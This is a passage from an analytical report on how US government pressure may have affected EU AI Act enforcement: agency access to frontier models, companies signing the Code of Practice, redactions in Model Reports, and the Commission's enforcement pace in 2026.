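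One explanation is that Mythos 5 was only ever open to selected partners. Lifting the ban made it legal to admit ENISA, but Anthropic had also just promised to coordinate its releases with the US government and may have wanted to settle that first. Bloomberg says that the American restrictions "further complicated" the talks, which implies they were already difficult. The US government probably lengthened the wait by more than 19 days but did not cause all of it.

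Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said why ENISA lacks access to Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether Washington was responsible for this too. The company may have made the decision for its own reasons.

No comparable delay is visible with OpenAI. The Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra a week after the model's release began, so whatever limits Washington had placed on OpenAI earlier in the year did not keep ENISA from the company's most advanced model in September.

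A second ban would create a legal conflict that did not exist in June. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model on the EU market and to fine a company that refuses. If the Commerce Department forbade the same access, the company would have to break one law or the other. It would probably obey the American government, because its staff and computers are in the United States. The Commission's strongest threat, taking the model off the European market, would have little effect because an American ban on foreign users would already have done that.

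### Whether companies held back from the Code

Leading companies signed up to the Code despite the administration's objections. Google agreed to sign it on the day Kratsios spoke. In *The Week in AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that every important AI company except Meta had accepted the safety section, and called this an underreported story. The companies had also taken part in the drafting. In May 2025, a few weeks after the American letter, the EU official who spoke to Euronews described them as "very proactive" and said they had not pulled back because of the new administration.

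Meta is the possible exception, but it gave its own reasons and had criticised the EU's AI rules long before Kratsios did. Its complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act resembles the US mission's, but this does not show who influenced whom. Meta may simply have felt safer refusing because the White House agreed with it.

The eight American companies that signed every chapter were still on the Commission's list in September 2026, after the tariff threats and the June order, and so was xAI. Anthropic depended most on the US government's goodwill that summer, yet it let an EU agency test Mythos 5 ten weeks after accepting the American conditions.

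American pressure would be more likely to work during a revision of the Code, when signatories would have to decide whether to accept the new text. A company could decline without the publicity of leaving the Code.

### Whether companies removed material from their reports

The Code lets signatories redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it. Neither the AI Office nor any company has said that a report contained such redactions. Since the reports are confidential, this silence is weak evidence that there were none.

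The June order shows how quickly a legal ground for redaction could appear, although, as Anthropic described it, the order covered use of the models and not documents about them. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. If it placed the model on the EU market that day, the Model Report was due then, or by 30 June with the delay the AI Office can allow. The ban was in force for almost all of that extra period. Anthropic has not said whether it filed the report on time, or whether its lawyers thought it could still send technical details about the model to Brussels.

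American law could also stop a company from sharing some test results. Suppose a company finds that its model can exploit an unknown flaw in software used by the US military, and the government classifies the finding. The company would have to withhold it, and its report to the AI Office would understate the model's abilities in the area where they were greatest.

Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the US administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies in July 2026. By September it had a voluntary framework that let officials access some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House does not plan to publish this framework, according to Axios (2026).

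The Code requires a company to tell the AI Office whether outsiders influenced its decision to release a model. A signatory that changed its safeguards after a US government review would therefore have to mention the review in its Model Report. The White House might prefer that the company leave it out, but the review framework is voluntary and not a national security law, so the company could not redact the passage by citing the framework alone.

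American officials can also learn about a model much earlier than the AI Office does. They could be using it 30 days before its release, while the AI Office might not receive the full Model Report until three weeks after, a gap of about seven weeks. The AI Office would have received nothing earlier even without the American access, but the gap gives the EU a reason to want the same. Virkkunen told Axios that the Commission was working on its own blueprint for testing before release.

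### Whether the Commission asked for less

Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken parts of it under lobbying from American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

The final Code gave some support to the view that American government pressure had weakened it, as members of the European Parliament complained about weaker provisions on risk and public transparency. But the technology companies had also asked for a lighter text. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory blamed corporate pressure. Because the companies and the government pushed in the same direction, outsiders cannot tell which of them, if either, was responsible for a particular deletion. The changes to public transparency also affected the public more than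 the AI Office, which still receives the full reports from signatories.

The dates are better evidence, and they are mostly inconsistent with a retreat. The year without enforcement was already in the law that the EU passed in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The EU later delayed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, but it kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. A Commission that wanted to please Washington would more likely have done the opposite, because the rules for these models affect American companies most.

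The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. No American official appears to have publicly attacked those requests. Political opinion in Washington had changed somewhat by then. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in September, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The administration still preferred voluntary promises. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the EU's binding rules with the accord Trump signed with technology companies that month.

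Asking a company questions is easier for the Commission than punishing it. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines, formal proceedings or demands for access to a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator with few staff, so this inaction does not show that the Commission was holding back because of American pressure. Nobody yet knows how the White House would react to a fine under the AI Act, or whether the Commission would impose one during a tariff dispute.

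The US has also tried persuasion. In June 2026 it offered the EU an AI partnership as part of its effort to build supply chains that do not depend on China. A one-page draft seen by Bloomberg called for cooperation on promoting regulation that supports innovation, according to Investor.bg's *САЩ предлагат на ЕС АІ партньорство*. The draft had few details, and some European governments worried that Washington would use the partnership to promote its own AI industry. If the EU agreed to such wording, American negotiators could cite it against a stricter version of the Code.
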